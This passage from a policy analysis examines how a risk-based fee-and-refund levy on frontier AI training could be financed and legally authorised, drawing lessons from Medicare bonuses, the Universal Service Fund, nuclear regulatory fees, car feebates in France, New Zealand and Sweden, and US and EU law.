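The fund could divide only what it has collected among developers, in proportion to their claims. In the first table, with the benchmark fixed at 0.62, four developers claim a total of $396 million and the fund has $36 million. It can pay them 9 cents on the dollar, so Developer 2 gets $16 million instead of $176 million. Under this rule, the fund can never run out of money. A developer above the benchmark still saves the full $100 million for each unit of charged risk it cuts, but a developer below the benchmark earns only about $9 million per unit.

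If the authority sets each year's benchmark at the previous year's average, the fund is still $360 million short in the first year. It balances in the second year if the scores and compute stay the same. If the average keeps falling by 0.02 a year, the fund is $60 million short every year, though the authority could allow for a predictable improvement. The one-year delay also doesn't remove the large developer's weaker incentive. Developer 1 saves $100 million in the year it cuts a unit of charged risk, but the cut lowers the next year's benchmark, which costs it $33 million.

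**Recalculating the fee.** Doubling the rate for both fees and refunds would double the shortfall to $720 million. If the authority raised only the fees, Developer 5 would pay for everyone else's refunds, and its bill would rise from $36 million to $396 million. Spreading the $360 million shortfall over all 30 units of compute would add $12 million a unit and result in the same payments as resetting the benchmark to 0.50.

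Promising a fixed refund is particularly dangerous. Suppose the authority guarantees $200 million to every safe developer in the ten-developer example, and an eleventh, safe developer enters. The four payers must now pay $350 million each. That leaves them $150 million, less than the refund, so one becomes safe. The remaining three would then have to pay $533 million each, more than their private gain, so they become safe too. The fund then owes $2.2 billion in refunds and has no income.

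The authority can build a reserve by setting the benchmark below the average score it expects. If it expects an average of 0.62 and sets the benchmark at 0.60, it collects $60 million a year more than it pays out. At that rate, saving $360 million would take six years. A reserve can cover a temporary shortfall, such as when a developer postpones a high-risk run until January, but not the continuing shortfall caused by a permanent improvement in scores. The law should say who gets the money if the reserve becomes too large, since a developer that leaves early may have paid for protection it never used.

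**Phasing in entrants.** The authority could give a new safe developer a third of a normal refund in its first year, two-thirds in its second and a full one from its third. In the ten-developer example, the six established safe developers would each receive $189 million in the first year, $180 million in the second and $171 million in the third, instead of dropping to $171 million at once. The entrant would receive $63 million in its first year and $120 million in its second. The phase-in gives established developers time to adjust, but also an advantage over a new competitor. An entrant might avoid the wait by buying a company that is already in the scheme. The authority should phase in only refunds. Newcomers should pay the full fee on high-risk runs from the start, because their runs are as dangerous as anyone else's.

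The safest arrangement is probably to fix the benchmark for a year or two, divide only what the fund has collected, and keep a small reserve for corrections. The flat charge would pay for research separately. Developers below the benchmark would have uncertain refunds, but they would know that they wouldn't owe a risk fee.

### Medicare's scaled bonuses

Medicare divides money in nearly this way under its Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which adjusts clinicians' payments according to a quality score out of 100. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, is keeping the benchmark at 75 points through the 2028 performance year (*2026 Quality Payment Program Final Rule Fact Sheet and Policy Comparison Table*, 2025). Clinicians therefore know the benchmark years ahead, but not how large a bonus will be.

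According to CMS's *2026 MIPS Payment Adjustment User Guide*, clinicians who score 18.75 points or less lose 9% of their payments for the services covered. The loss shrinks as the score rises and reaches zero at 75 points. Clinicians above 75 get a bonus, which before scaling rises to 9% at 100 points. HFMA's *CY 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary Part III* (2025) explains that the law requires the system to be budget-neutral, so Medicare multiplies every bonus by a scaling factor to make the estimated increases equal the estimated decreases. The federal regulation, published in the eCFR, caps this factor at 3.

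Suppose 100 medical practices each earn $1 million from Medicare, and most score 95 points while the rest score 50. A score of 50 costs a practice $30,000, and a score of 95 earns it a nominal bonus of $72,000.

| Practices scoring 50 | Practices scoring 95 | Penalties collected | Scaling factor | Bonus for each practice scoring 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | $300,000 | 0.05 | $3,333 |
| 50 | 50 | $1.5 million | 0.42 | $30,000 |
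| 90 | 10 | $2.7 million | 3 (the maximum) | $216,000 |

When 90 practices do well, each gets a bonus of a third of 1%. A good practice still has a reason to stay above 75 points, because the penalties don't shrink. It has little reason to pay for anything that would raise its score from 85 to 95, since the extra bonus would be less than $2,000. In the last row, the cap leaves $540,000 of the penalties unspent.

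An AI levy would have the same problem if most developers were below the benchmark. Small bonuses are acceptable if the law requires only that every developer meet a certain standard. But if the aim is for the best developers to keep finding better precautions, scaled refunds will probably not pay for much of that work, and the authority would do better to fund it with grants from the flat charge.

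A cap on the subsidy each developer can receive is useful when most developers are high-risk. Without one, a single safe developer among four high-risk ones would collect all their fees, and the assessor's judgment of that developer could be worth billions. The rules should also specify where the money above the cap goes. A levy authority could put it in the reserve.

Medicare also has to deal with exit. HFMA reports an official estimate that between 375,000 and 482,200 clinicians will leave MIPS in the 2026 performance year because they qualify through other payment models. Their departure leaves more money for the remaining clinicians if they would have received bonuses, and less if they would have paid penalties. The scaling factor keeps the accounts balanced either way. Medicare bases its 2026 payment adjustments on performance in 2024, so a clinician waits about two years to learn what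 an improvement was worth. A levy authority should aim for a shorter delay, because an AI model from two years earlier is usually obsolete.

### The Universal Service Fund's shrinking base

The US Universal Service Fund leaves the companies that pay into it to bear the uncertainty. It spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks and on discounts for low-income households, schools and health centres. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimates how much the programmes will need in the next quarter and charges telecoms companies a percentage, called the contribution factor, of their revenue from interstate and international services.

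FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) gives the calculation. Companies usually pass the charge on to customers and then report it as revenue, so the FCC subtracts it from the base to avoid charging a fee on the fee. It also allows for 1% of the money not coming in. The factor is therefore

R ÷ ((B − R) × 0.99)

where R is the money required and B is the companies' reported revenue. For July to September 2026, R was about $2.00 billion and B about $7.22 billion. With these rounded amounts the formula gives 38.7%, and the official figure was 38.8%.

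Most of the recent figures come from *Contribution Factors*, a table from USAC, the company that administers the fund. The factor for the last quarter of 2026 comes from USAC's *Announcements* (2026), and the one for early 2027 comes from Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (2026).

| Quarter | Contribution factor |
|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 32.6% |
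| January–March 2024 | 34.6% |
| January–March 2025 | 36.3% |
| January–March 2026 | 37.6% |
| July–September 2026 | 38.8% |
| October–December 2026 | 42.0% |
| January–March 2027 | 48.3% |

Higher spending explains little of the long-run rise in the contribution factor. Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected to Reach Record 42.3%* (2026) quotes Billy Jack Gregg, an analyst and former consumer advocate, who says the base shrank from about $75 billion in 2003 to $32.3 billion in 2025 as traditional voice revenue declined. Programme costs rose only from about $6 billion in 2010 to between $8 billion and $9 billion in recent years. If the fund had needed exactly $8 billion in both 2003 and 2025, the 57% fall in the base would still have nearly tripled the factor under the formula, from about 12% to 33%.

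The FCC has also used leftover money much like a reserve. It applied about $125 million of unused funds to the third quarter of 2026, for which Gregg had expected a factor of 42.3%. Without that money, the formula would have produced a factor of about 42%. This delayed a rate above 40% by only one quarter. Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that FCC staff had revised the projections in nine of the previous thirteen quarters. A levy authority should publish a rule for using its reserve, so that developers don't have to guess whether officials will step in.

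Administrators also correct for earlier forecasting errors. The FCC's *Proposed First Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025) starts from projected demand of $2.152 billion for that quarter and subtracts $153 million for errors in earlier periods. After other items, companies had to contribute $2.061 billion.

USAC also corrects for errors in each company's own forecast. Its *Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026) explains that companies pay on projected revenue and report the actual amount the following April. A company that overestimated gets a refund at the average of the year's two lowest factors (37.3% for 2026), and one that underestimated pays the difference at the average of the two highest (40.4%). Leaving aside the adjustment for passed-on charges, a $10 million overestimate would bring a refund of $3.73 million, and an underestimate of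 the same size would bring an extra bill of $4.04 million.

An AI levy could copy this rule for its provisional bills. A developer that understated a run's compute would pay the difference at a higher rate, so that it couldn't profit from a low forecast. The gap between the rates would probably have to be wider than the Universal Service Fund's, because a developer that delays a bill of several hundred million dollars can spend the money on training in the meantime.

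Lawmakers have been trying for years to find a broader base. Gregg wants broadband providers to contribute, and FCC chairman Brendan Carr supports including technology companies. *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* (Keith, 2026) discusses charging the operators of large data centres, some of whom also train frontier models. *USF Working Group 'Getting Closer and Closer' to Discussion Draft* (Neenan, 2026) reports that broadband providers and big technology companies have each argued that the other should contribute, and that a group of lawmakers was still working on a draft in October 2026. The fund's base was shrinking long before the current court challenge to its administrator.

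The comparison with an AI levy isn't exact, because customers were leaving traditional phone services for reasons other than the charge. Still, it shows that even a broad base can shrink. The base of a levy on training compute could shrink too if developers came to rely more on inference. The authority would then have to raise the rate on the remaining training, which would give developers another reason to shift. The original law should therefore let the authority extend the flat charge to other kinds of frontier compute, since companies that don't yet pay will resist being added later.

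### Nuclear fees when a reactor closes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also sets its fees to match its costs. The law requires it to recover approximately 100% of its annual budget, apart from certain excluded activities (*Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*). In its proposal for that year, the NRC expected to collect $819.7 million (American Nuclear Society, *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal*, 2026). Of this, $189.4 million would come from charges for specific services, such as reviewing an application, and $630.3 million from annual fees.

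PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Adjusts Fees, With Discounts for Reactor Developers* gives the annual fees for 2025. An operating power reactor owed $5.319 million, plus $326,000 for spent fuel storage and decommissioning (shutting a plant down safely). If an owner closed a reactor and paid only the smaller fee, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would lose $5.319 million a year. Recovering that from, say, 90 remaining reactors would raise each one's $5.319 million fee by about $59,000, or 1.1%.

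The same rule would be much harsher with only a few payers. If five equal AI developers shared the cost of a $400 million research programme, each would pay $80 million. If one left, the others would each pay $100 million, an increase of 25%, and if a second left, the remaining three would each pay $133 million. A regulator can offset some of the loss because it has one fewer company to inspect, but a research programme costs the same however many developers pay. A levy authority therefore needs either a limit on how fast the flat charge can rise or permission to cut its grants when a large developer leaves.

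The reactor fee has been fairly steady. It fell slightly in 2025, from $5.336 million, and PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Nuke Fees for 2026* (2026) reports a proposed rise of 4.4%, to $5.553 million. But the arrangement isn't fully self-financing, because taxpayers cover the excluded activities. These came to just over $152 million in the 2026 proposal, $15 million more than the year before.

Some of the exclusions apply to small groups and new entrants. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) excludes more of the cost of regulating non-power facilities from fees, to keep annual fees fair and stable for that class. Companies applying to build advanced reactors pay a reduced hourly rate, and the NRC also excludes support costs that it can't include in that rate. Entrants therefore get a discount that doesn't raise established companies' fees. An AI levy that offered new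 developers the same discount without public money would have to charge other developers more or spend less on safety.

The smaller fee for closed reactors is also worth copying. A developer that stops training still has its old models, which thieves could steal. It could pay a reduced fee until it had deleted the dangerous ones. The fee would cover the cost of inspecting their security and reduce the fund's shortfall after training stopped.

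## What fee-and-rebate schemes for cars show

France and New Zealand both launched car feebates with a benchmark fixed in advance, expecting the fees to pay for the rebates. Both schemes soon ran deficits because buyers switched to cleaner cars faster than officials had forecast. France kept its scheme but changed the rates repeatedly, while New Zealand closed its scheme after two and a half years. Sweden stopped paying rebates but kept the fee.

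### France's first schedule

France announced its bonus-malus (roughly, "reward and penalty") in October 2007 and applied it to new cars from January 2008. The reward or penalty depended on the car's rated carbon dioxide emissions, in grams per kilometre.

| Emissions (g/km) | Rebate or fee | Share of sales in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or less | €5,000 rebate | None |
| 61–100 | €1,000 rebate | 0.0% |
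| 101–120 | €700 rebate | 18.4% |
| 121–130 | €200 rebate | 10.2% |
| 131–160 | Nothing | 45.4% |
| 161–165 | €200 fee | 3.2% |
| 166–200 | €750 fee | 15.9% |
| 201–250 | €1,600 fee | 5.0% |
| 251 or more | €2,600 fee | 1.9% |

The government planned for the scheme to break even, but *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation* (D'Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin, 2013) reports that it cost €285 million in 2008. The schedule left some room for buyers to change what they bought. At the 2007 sales shares, fees would have raised about €255 per car sold, and rebates would have cost about €149. But cars in the 101–120 gram class rose from about 20% of sales at the end of 2007 to nearly 50% at the start of 2009, although their rebate averaged less than 5% of the list price. Over the same period, the 166–200 gram class fell from nearly 15% to 5%.

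Price may not explain all of the change in car sales. The €200 fee reduced a model's market share by more than the €2,600 fee did. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues suggest that buyers of very large cars already knew how much those cars polluted, while buyers of mid-sized cars learned something about pollution from the fee. In *Disentangling Sources of Vehicle Emissions Reduction in France*, D'Haultfœuille, Durrmeyer and Février (2016) also find that buyers' tastes moved towards low-emission cars, with timing consistent with the introduction of energy labels and then of the feebate.

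### How total emissions could rise while the average fell

To estimate the effect on emissions, D'Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin compared registrations of private cars in September–November 2007 with those in March–May 2008. They modelled which cars people would have bought without the feebate, and used a national travel survey to estimate how far people would have driven them. In this model, the feebate cut the average emissions of new cars by 4% but raised the number sold by 13%. If every car covered the same distance, the new cars together would emit nearly 9% more than without the feebate. The rebates made small cars cheap enough to attract people who would otherwise have kept an old car or bought none.

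The next table breaks down the estimated change in emissions, in thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide per quarter. The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding and some very small effects.

| Source of the change | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers choose cleaner cars | −80.5 | −911.0 |
| People drive further because fuel costs them less | +6.1 | +499.4 |
| More cars are on the road | +10.9 | +1,734.0 |
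| Factories build more cars | +232.0 | +232.0 |
| Owners replace small cars sooner and keep large ones longer | Not counted | −506.0 |
| Total | +168.8 | +1,048.5 |

In the short run, nearly all the damage comes from manufacturing. The long-run column shows that total car emissions would rise by 9.2% once the whole stock of cars had turned over.

The short-run estimate is fairly convincing. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the scheme had started a year earlier, they found no significant effect, so the usual seasonal pattern probably isn't responsible. The long-run estimate is much less reliable. It assumes that sales would stay at their level from three months in spring 2008, which would make the stock of cars permanently 8.9% larger. Three months is weak evidence for a permanent change, because some buyers may have just replaced their cars early. The main estimate also leaves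 out any improvement by carmakers, though emissions still rise if all new cars become 5% more efficient.

D'Haultfœuille and co-authors blame the long-run increase on a benchmark that was too high and rebates that were too generous, and don't conclude that feebates are a bad idea. In their model, moving each rebate down a step (€1,000 to €700, €700 to €200, and €200 to nothing) would have removed the increase, leaving a small estimated reduction that is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

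A self-financing scheme can also achieve very little. Bansal and Dua (2022), in *Fuel consumption elasticities, rebound effect and feebate effectiveness*, simulated a revenue-neutral feebate for China and India, with average fees and rebates of up to about 15% of a car's price. It saved only about 0.7% of fuel. The simulation holds the number of cars fixed, so the problem seen in France can't arise in it.

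### How France changed the scheme

Ramji, Sperling and Fulton (2024), in *Sustainable Market Incentives*, call the French scheme a strong success and say that regular revisions of the benchmark have let the scheme take in more than it pays out. They study how to finance the move to electric cars, so their verdict doesn't contradict the finding about total emissions in 2008.

By 2021, France's fees began at 133 grams of CO2 per kilometre and rose along a curve as emissions increased. Only cars that emitted less than 20 grams, in practice electric ones, and cost less than €45,000 earned the standard rebate of €6,000. From 2022, France also charged €10 for every kilogram a car weighed above 1,800.

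In 2024, France made the rebate for electric cars depend on an environmental score, based on estimated emissions from making the car. In a preliminary paper, *The Trade-Off Between Decarbonization and Reshoring*, Malgouyres, Mayer and Nolden (2025) found that after the change, sales of models that lost the rebate fell by 60% relative to models that kept it. Some buyers presumably switched to models that kept the rebate, so total sales of electric cars need not have fallen nearly that much.

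The rebate seems to have persuaded few people to buy an electric car. IPP's *The eco-bonus-malus scheme* (2026), which matches registrations from 2022 and 2023 with tax records, estimates that about 80% of electric-car buyers would have bought one without the rebate. At €6,000 a car, the rebate cost about €30,000 for each additional electric car. IPP also finds that the fee was more effective than the rebate at reducing new cars' emissions per kilometre.

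### New Zealand's Clean Car Discount

New Zealand's scheme covered new cars and used imports. The schedule for new ones, in New Zealand dollars, changed twice.

| | From July 2021 | From April 2022 | From July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebate for an electric car | $8,625 | $8,625 | $7,015 |
| Other cars with a rebate | Plug-in hybrids | Up to 146 g/km | Up to 100 g/km |
| No rebate or fee | All other cars | 147–191 g/km | 101–149 g/km |
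| Fee | None | $345 to $5,175, from 192 g/km | $575 to $6,900, from 150 g/km |

The government meant the fees to cover rebates and administration over ten years, and it lent the scheme about $300 million as a reserve. According to the Ministry of Transport's *Supplementary Analysis Report* (2023), the transport agency had to repay the loan only if the scheme ran a surplus, so taxpayers carried the risk from the start.

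In the first three months with fees, the scheme took in $25 million and paid out $33 million, the NZ Herald reported. Michael Wood, the transport minister, said fees and rebates were becoming nearly equal and the reserve would be enough. The gap then widened. The table combines the Ministry of Transport's figures, including those it released after the scheme ended (Ministry of Transport, 2024), with the final accounts in Waka Kotahi NZ Transport Agency's *The Clean Car Discount ended on 31 December 2023*.

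| Period | Rebates | Fees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021–March 2022 | $74 million | None | $74 million |
| April–December 2022 | $238 million | $108 million | $130 million |
| January–October 2023 | $241 million | $161 million | $80 million |
| November 2023 to final accounts | $64 million | $28 million | $36 million |
| Whole scheme | $617 million | $297 million | $320 million |

Over its life, the scheme paid 192,100 rebates averaging about $3,200 and charged 128,300 fees averaging about $2,300. The average fee would have had to be about $4,800 to cover the rebates. Demand for electric cars and the decision to extend rebates to hybrids and efficient petrol cars contributed more to the shortfall than the decision to start paying rebates nine months before charging any fees. The ministry blamed much of the shortfall on those nine months, but they account for less than a quarter of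 it.

Officials expected that, without changes, rebates would total $369–438 million in 2023 and fees $141–145 million. The government therefore cut most rebates, extended the fees to more cars and added $100 million to the reserve. The fee on a new car emitting 200 grams rose from $805 to $3,450. Infometrics warned in *The cost of fixing the Clean Car Discount deficit is higher emissions* (2023) that closing the gap would weaken the incentive to buy hybrid and electric cars. The ministry agreed, but expected to lose only about 4% of the emission cuts forecast up to 2050 from the feebate and a related standard for importers.

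The repair had partly worked by October. Fees covered two-thirds of rebates in 2023, up from 45% in April–December 2022. A new government nevertheless closed the scheme on 31 December 2023. By then the scheme had used $337 million of public money, including administration. The Ministry of Transport (2023) estimated that closure would add 0.7–1.3 million tonnes of emissions by 2035.

The evidence on the scheme's effects is weaker than for France, because it mostly compares New Zealand before and after the scheme began. Average emissions of imported vehicles fell by 22%, from 187 to 145 grams, after earlier falling by 1.9% a year. In a survey, 62% of electric-car owners said the scheme had led them to buy sooner. But the price of the cheapest new electric car also dropped from about $65,000 to $44,500, and the importers' standard took effect in 2023. The scheme very probably sped up the change,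 though nobody has shown by how much.

### Sweden's lower benchmark

Sweden introduced its bonus-malus in 2018. In the 2021 schedule, which Ramji and colleagues set out, the benchmark was 90 grams, so nearly every ordinary petrol or diesel car was above it. The charge was 107 kronor for each gram between 90 and 130, and 132 kronor for each gram beyond that. The owner of a car emitting 150 grams therefore paid 6,920 kronor on top of the annual tax in each of the car's first three years. Cars below 90 grams qualified for a rebate that grew as their emissions fell, up to 70,000 kronor or a quarter of the price.

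The buyer of an electric car could thus receive more than three times what the owner of the 150-gram car paid over three years, and receive it much sooner. With a low benchmark, many buyers pay at first, but the scheme can still run a deficit if rebates are this large and electric cars become popular. Sweden ended the rebate for cars ordered after 8 November 2022 and kept the higher tax.

### Rushed purchases and steps in the schedule

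Any change to the rates gives buyers a reason to buy early or wait. In France, registrations of the most polluting cars jumped in December 2007, the last month without a fee, and slumped in January. New Zealand's ministry reports similar spikes and troughs before its changes. These swings were expensive for importers because shipping and warehousing are slow to adjust.

A long notice period gives suppliers time to adapt, but it also gives buyers more time to rush to buy before the rules change. New Zealand decided on its 2023 changes in April and applied them in July. Importers of new cars had asked for eight or nine months' notice because customers could wait a year for delivery. Many importers were left with hybrids that no longer qualified for a rebate.

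France's schedule also had steps. A car emitting 120 grams earned €700 and one emitting 121 grams earned €200, so a single gram was worth €500. Many buyers moved just below the line, which explains why such large shifts between classes produced only a modest fall in average emissions. Carmakers then made marginal improvements to get their models into a better class. D'Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin mention that Sallee and Slemrod had already observed carmakers responding in this way in Canada. (Some bunching in France predates the feebate, because energy labels and a tax on company cars already used the same classes.)

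In 2017 France replaced the steps in its fee with a curve, so that each extra gram of CO2 per kilometre raised the fee, but it kept steps in the rebate. Italy introduced a scheme with steps in 2019. Under New Zealand's final schedule, buyers received $1,725 for a new car emitting 100 grams per kilometre and nothing for one emitting 101.

### Whether rebates are easier to keep than fees

Rebates are easier to start than fees. New Zealand paid rebates for nine months before it charged anyone. France kept its feebate, but the Constitutional Court rejected a carbon tax planned for the following year, and the government gave the tax up because it was unpopular.

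Once a scheme costs the treasury money, its rebates are at risk of being cut. Sweden dropped them and kept the fee, France limited them to electric cars, and New Zealand cut most of them before it abolished both fees and rebates. Critics can also object that rebates go to people who don't need them. New Zealand's ministry worried that wealthy households were most able to buy new electric cars, although 56% of buyers of used imports had received a rebate by the end of 2022, compared with 39% of buyers of new cars.

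People resist fees most when they have no alternative to paying. Less than 1% of the utes (pickup trucks) that entered New Zealand's fleet in 2022 were low-emission models, so a farmer who needed a ute had to pay the fee. The government considered exempting the more efficient diesel utes, but this would have cost the scheme $12–22 million a year and encouraged people to buy those utes.

### What carries over to frontier training

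The rise in total emissions under the French scheme is the most important warning for an AI levy, because refunds based on compute also reward growth. If the industry's average risk score halved while its compute tripled, total charged risk would rise by 50%. The authority should therefore publish total charged risk as well as the average score, and decide in advance what it will do if the total rises.

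The deficits are easier to avoid in a scheme for AI developers. A car buyer has to know the rebate when signing the contract, so the state must promise a sum before it knows how many people will claim it. A developer can wait until the end of the year for its share of whatever the fund has collected. The authority should also collect provisional fees before it pays the first refunds, whereas New Zealand paid rebates before it collected fees.

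Forecasts will probably be less accurate for AI than for cars. New Zealand had data on about 300,000 vehicles a year and had seen suppliers' confidential plans, yet its forecast range for rebates in 2023 was $69 million wide. A levy authority could ask each of five developers what it intends to train, but a single change of plan could make the whole forecast wrong, and no past scheme shows how strongly developers respond to a fee.

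Replacing steps with a curve won't be enough if assessors give only whole-number scores. At $10 million a point for every 10^26 operations, a run of 10^27 operations costs $100 million more with a score of 6 than with a 5. A car's rating comes from a standard test, but two competent assessors could easily differ by a point on an AI model. Averaging several assessors' scores would make the steps smaller and reduce what a developer gains by persuading one of them. Gaming would still be harder to detect than with cars. Researchers could see bunching among the 950 versions of cars on sale in France, but no such pattern would stand out among five developers.

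France's environmental score for electric cars resembles an AI risk score more than tailpipe emissions do, because officials have to estimate it. Sales of car models that lost the rebate fell sharply, which suggests that companies might fight hard over such an estimate. But France's €200 fee had an outsized effect, which suggests that a published score could influence an AI developer's customers even where the fee is small.

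A rush to start training before the fee rises would be more dangerous than a rush to buy cars, because a developer in a hurry may skip security work. Buying a large car in December instead of January mostly just changes the date of the purchase. The authority could reduce the temptation to rush by charging each operation at the rate in force on the day it takes place, so that a developer that started early would pay the new rate on the rest of the run. The developer could still speed up the run, so the minimum security standard would have to apply from the first day.

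An AI scheme also needs to adjust its benchmark differently. France planned to lower its thresholds by 5 grams every two years, to give carmakers time to redesign their cars. That pace would be far too slow for an industry in which one company's spending on compute can quadruple within a year. With cars, technical progress and the feebate both push emissions down, so a fixed benchmark tends to leave the fund short. AI models may become more dangerous as they become more capable, even while safeguards improve, so average risk scores could move either way. If they rose, a fixed benchmark would produce a surplus even as the risk grew.

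The objection about utes could apply to AI as well. A developer with a high score can usually improve its security or test for longer. But if nobody yet knows how to make a model of a certain capability safe, the developer can only pay the levy or not train the model. The authority then has to decide whether paying the levy should be enough to permit such a run.

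## Giving the scheme legal authority and control over the money

A levy authority can't charge anyone until a law gives it the power to do so. What that law must contain depends on whether a court would treat the levy as a tax, a regulatory fee or a penalty, and the court isn't bound by the name used in the statute.

| Type of charge | What the payer pays for | Who usually sets the amount | Where the money usually goes |
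|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Public spending, or the right to carry on a lawful but discouraged activity | The legislature | The treasury, unless the law reserves it |
| Regulatory fee | A service to the payer, or the cost of supervising it | An agency, up to its costs | The agency, if the law lets it keep the money |
| Penalty | Breaking a rule | An agency or court, up to a legal maximum | The treasury |

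One bill could include a fee, a tax and a penalty. Suppose Developer A owes $120 million (an invented figure, like the others in this section's worked examples). Of this, $5 million is a fee for inspecting the developer's own training run. Another $95 million funds research on deceptive models, which is closer to a tax because the whole public benefits from the research. The remaining $20 million is a penalty for hiding part of the run from auditors.

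The US Supreme Court drew roughly this line in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), when it limited an agency's general fee power to charges for benefits the payer receives. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court upheld a payment for going without health insurance as a tax, although Congress had called it a penalty. The payment was modest, and people who made it had broken no law. A risk fee set above the private gain, so that no sensible developer would choose to pay it, looks more like a penalty. Congress could probably still impose it under its power to regulate commerce. But *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) gave people accused of securities fraud the right to a jury trial before they owe civil penalties, so a developer might demand one too.

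The label can also determine how many votes a law needs. In California, home to several frontier developers, a state tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, while a charge that only covers reasonable regulatory costs needs a simple majority.

### FCC v. Consumers' Research

The leading American case on who may set the rate concerns the Universal Service Fund, the telecoms scheme with the rising contribution factor. The statute sets no rate or maximum. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had therefore given away its power to tax. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three.

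Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, applied the usual test for delegated power, which is whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and refused to apply a stricter test to taxes. The statute requires the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount for universal service. The majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC may not collect more than the programmes need. The statute also describes which services and customers the money is for. The majority reasoned that requiring a numerical cap would add little, because Congress could set an absurdly high one. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress must decide more about a tax than this, starting with its rate or an upper limit.

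A flat charge for safety research fits the ruling well because Congress could define the research programme and tell the authority to raise enough to pay for it. The risk fee is harder to fit because it is meant to change behaviour and no budget limits it. Requiring a fee "high enough to make the high-risk course unprofitable" arguably gives the agency an intelligible principle, but it would also let the agency choose between $60 million and $600 million based on its own estimate. Congress would be safer putting the formula and a maximum rate per point in the statute, which might satisfy even the dissenters.

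The Court also accepted the role of USAC, a private company that prepares the forecasts behind the contribution factor, because the FCC makes the decisions. On that reasoning, a private assessor could propose a risk score if a public authority remained free to change it.

In the later case *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), however, the Court held that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. An agency with a general duty to regulate AI safety should therefore not assume that it can charge a levy; it needs a law that explicitly authorizes one.

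The law needs another clause to reserve the money for safety, because the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation. In a 2024 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Supreme Court ruled that a standing law naming the source and purpose of the money is enough, so Congress needn't vote on the fund each year. Congress can still redirect the money later, just as New York and New Jersey have both spent telephone charges collected for emergency call centres on other things. A legal reservation probably lasts longer when the recipients include organisations with the influence to defend it, though including them creates other problems.

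### Unanimity and state aid in the European Union

In the EU, the project could end if the levy is classified as a tax. Most tax measures need the agreement of all 27 governments, and the power to pass single-market laws by a qualified majority excludes "fiscal provisions". A proposed tax on digital services failed in 2019 after Ireland, Sweden and Denmark opposed it.

Supervisory fees are easier to enact. The Digital Services Act, which passed by majority, charges very large platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. At that rate, an AI developer with a profit of $2 billion would owe $1 million, and one with a loss would owe nothing, so a similar fee can pay for inspectors but not a research programme. Such fees also depend on correct procedure. Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled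 the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions instead of in a general legal act.

Banks' contributions to the Single Resolution Fund, which pays for handling failing banks, are a closer precedent. They are compulsory, vary with risk and go into a reserved fund, and the EU created them by majority vote. However, governments also signed a separate treaty to move the money from national funds into the common one. An AI levy with the same design might avoid the EU's unanimity rule for taxes if it paid for managing risks that the payers create, but opponents would certainly challenge this in court. Any country could also enact its own tax.

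Paying the money out may count as state aid. EU law generally forbids governments to give selected companies an advantage that distorts competition, unless the Commission approves it or an exemption applies. Money from a compulsory levy usually counts as the state's if the state controls it. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch trading scheme for nitrogen oxides involved state aid, because large plants that beat an emission standard received credits they could sell. The Commission had approved that scheme, so the ruling didn't prohibit the design, but a refund to Developer B would probably need approval too.

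Research subsidies can cover only up to a set share of a project's cost. The exemption the Commission adopted in 2014 set basic limits of 100% for fundamental research, 50% for industrial research and 25% for experimental development. If B spent its $30 million refund on experimental development, the project would have to cost at least $120 million. Grants to universities for non-commercial research mostly fall outside these rules, which is another reason to spend the fund's money on work outside the developers.

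### American bills after the 2026 elections

None of the three main American proposals, as published or reported by early December 2026, includes a levy for safety.

The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. After the elections, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, began rewriting the bill, perhaps without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for more incident reporting and for audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The July summary from Trahan's office lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order, but does not describe a safety fund.

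Anthropic's draft bill is still private, but CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that it would let laboratories pay their evaluators, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists testing, safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports among the bill's duties. Neither account mentions a levy. The House token-tax bill, H.R. 10044, would impose a tax, but Osmonbekov reports that the money would go to jobs.

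Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027 lapse with the current Congress. In the next one, according to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. A levy has a procedural advantage because, as Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can pass tax measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes most bills need. But the Senate's rules exclude provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to a policy change. The fee and the spending might qualify, while the binding minimum standard and the assessor's right to inspect probably would not. A levy passed this way could therefore lose the safeguards that stop developers from paying the fee instead of meeting the standard.

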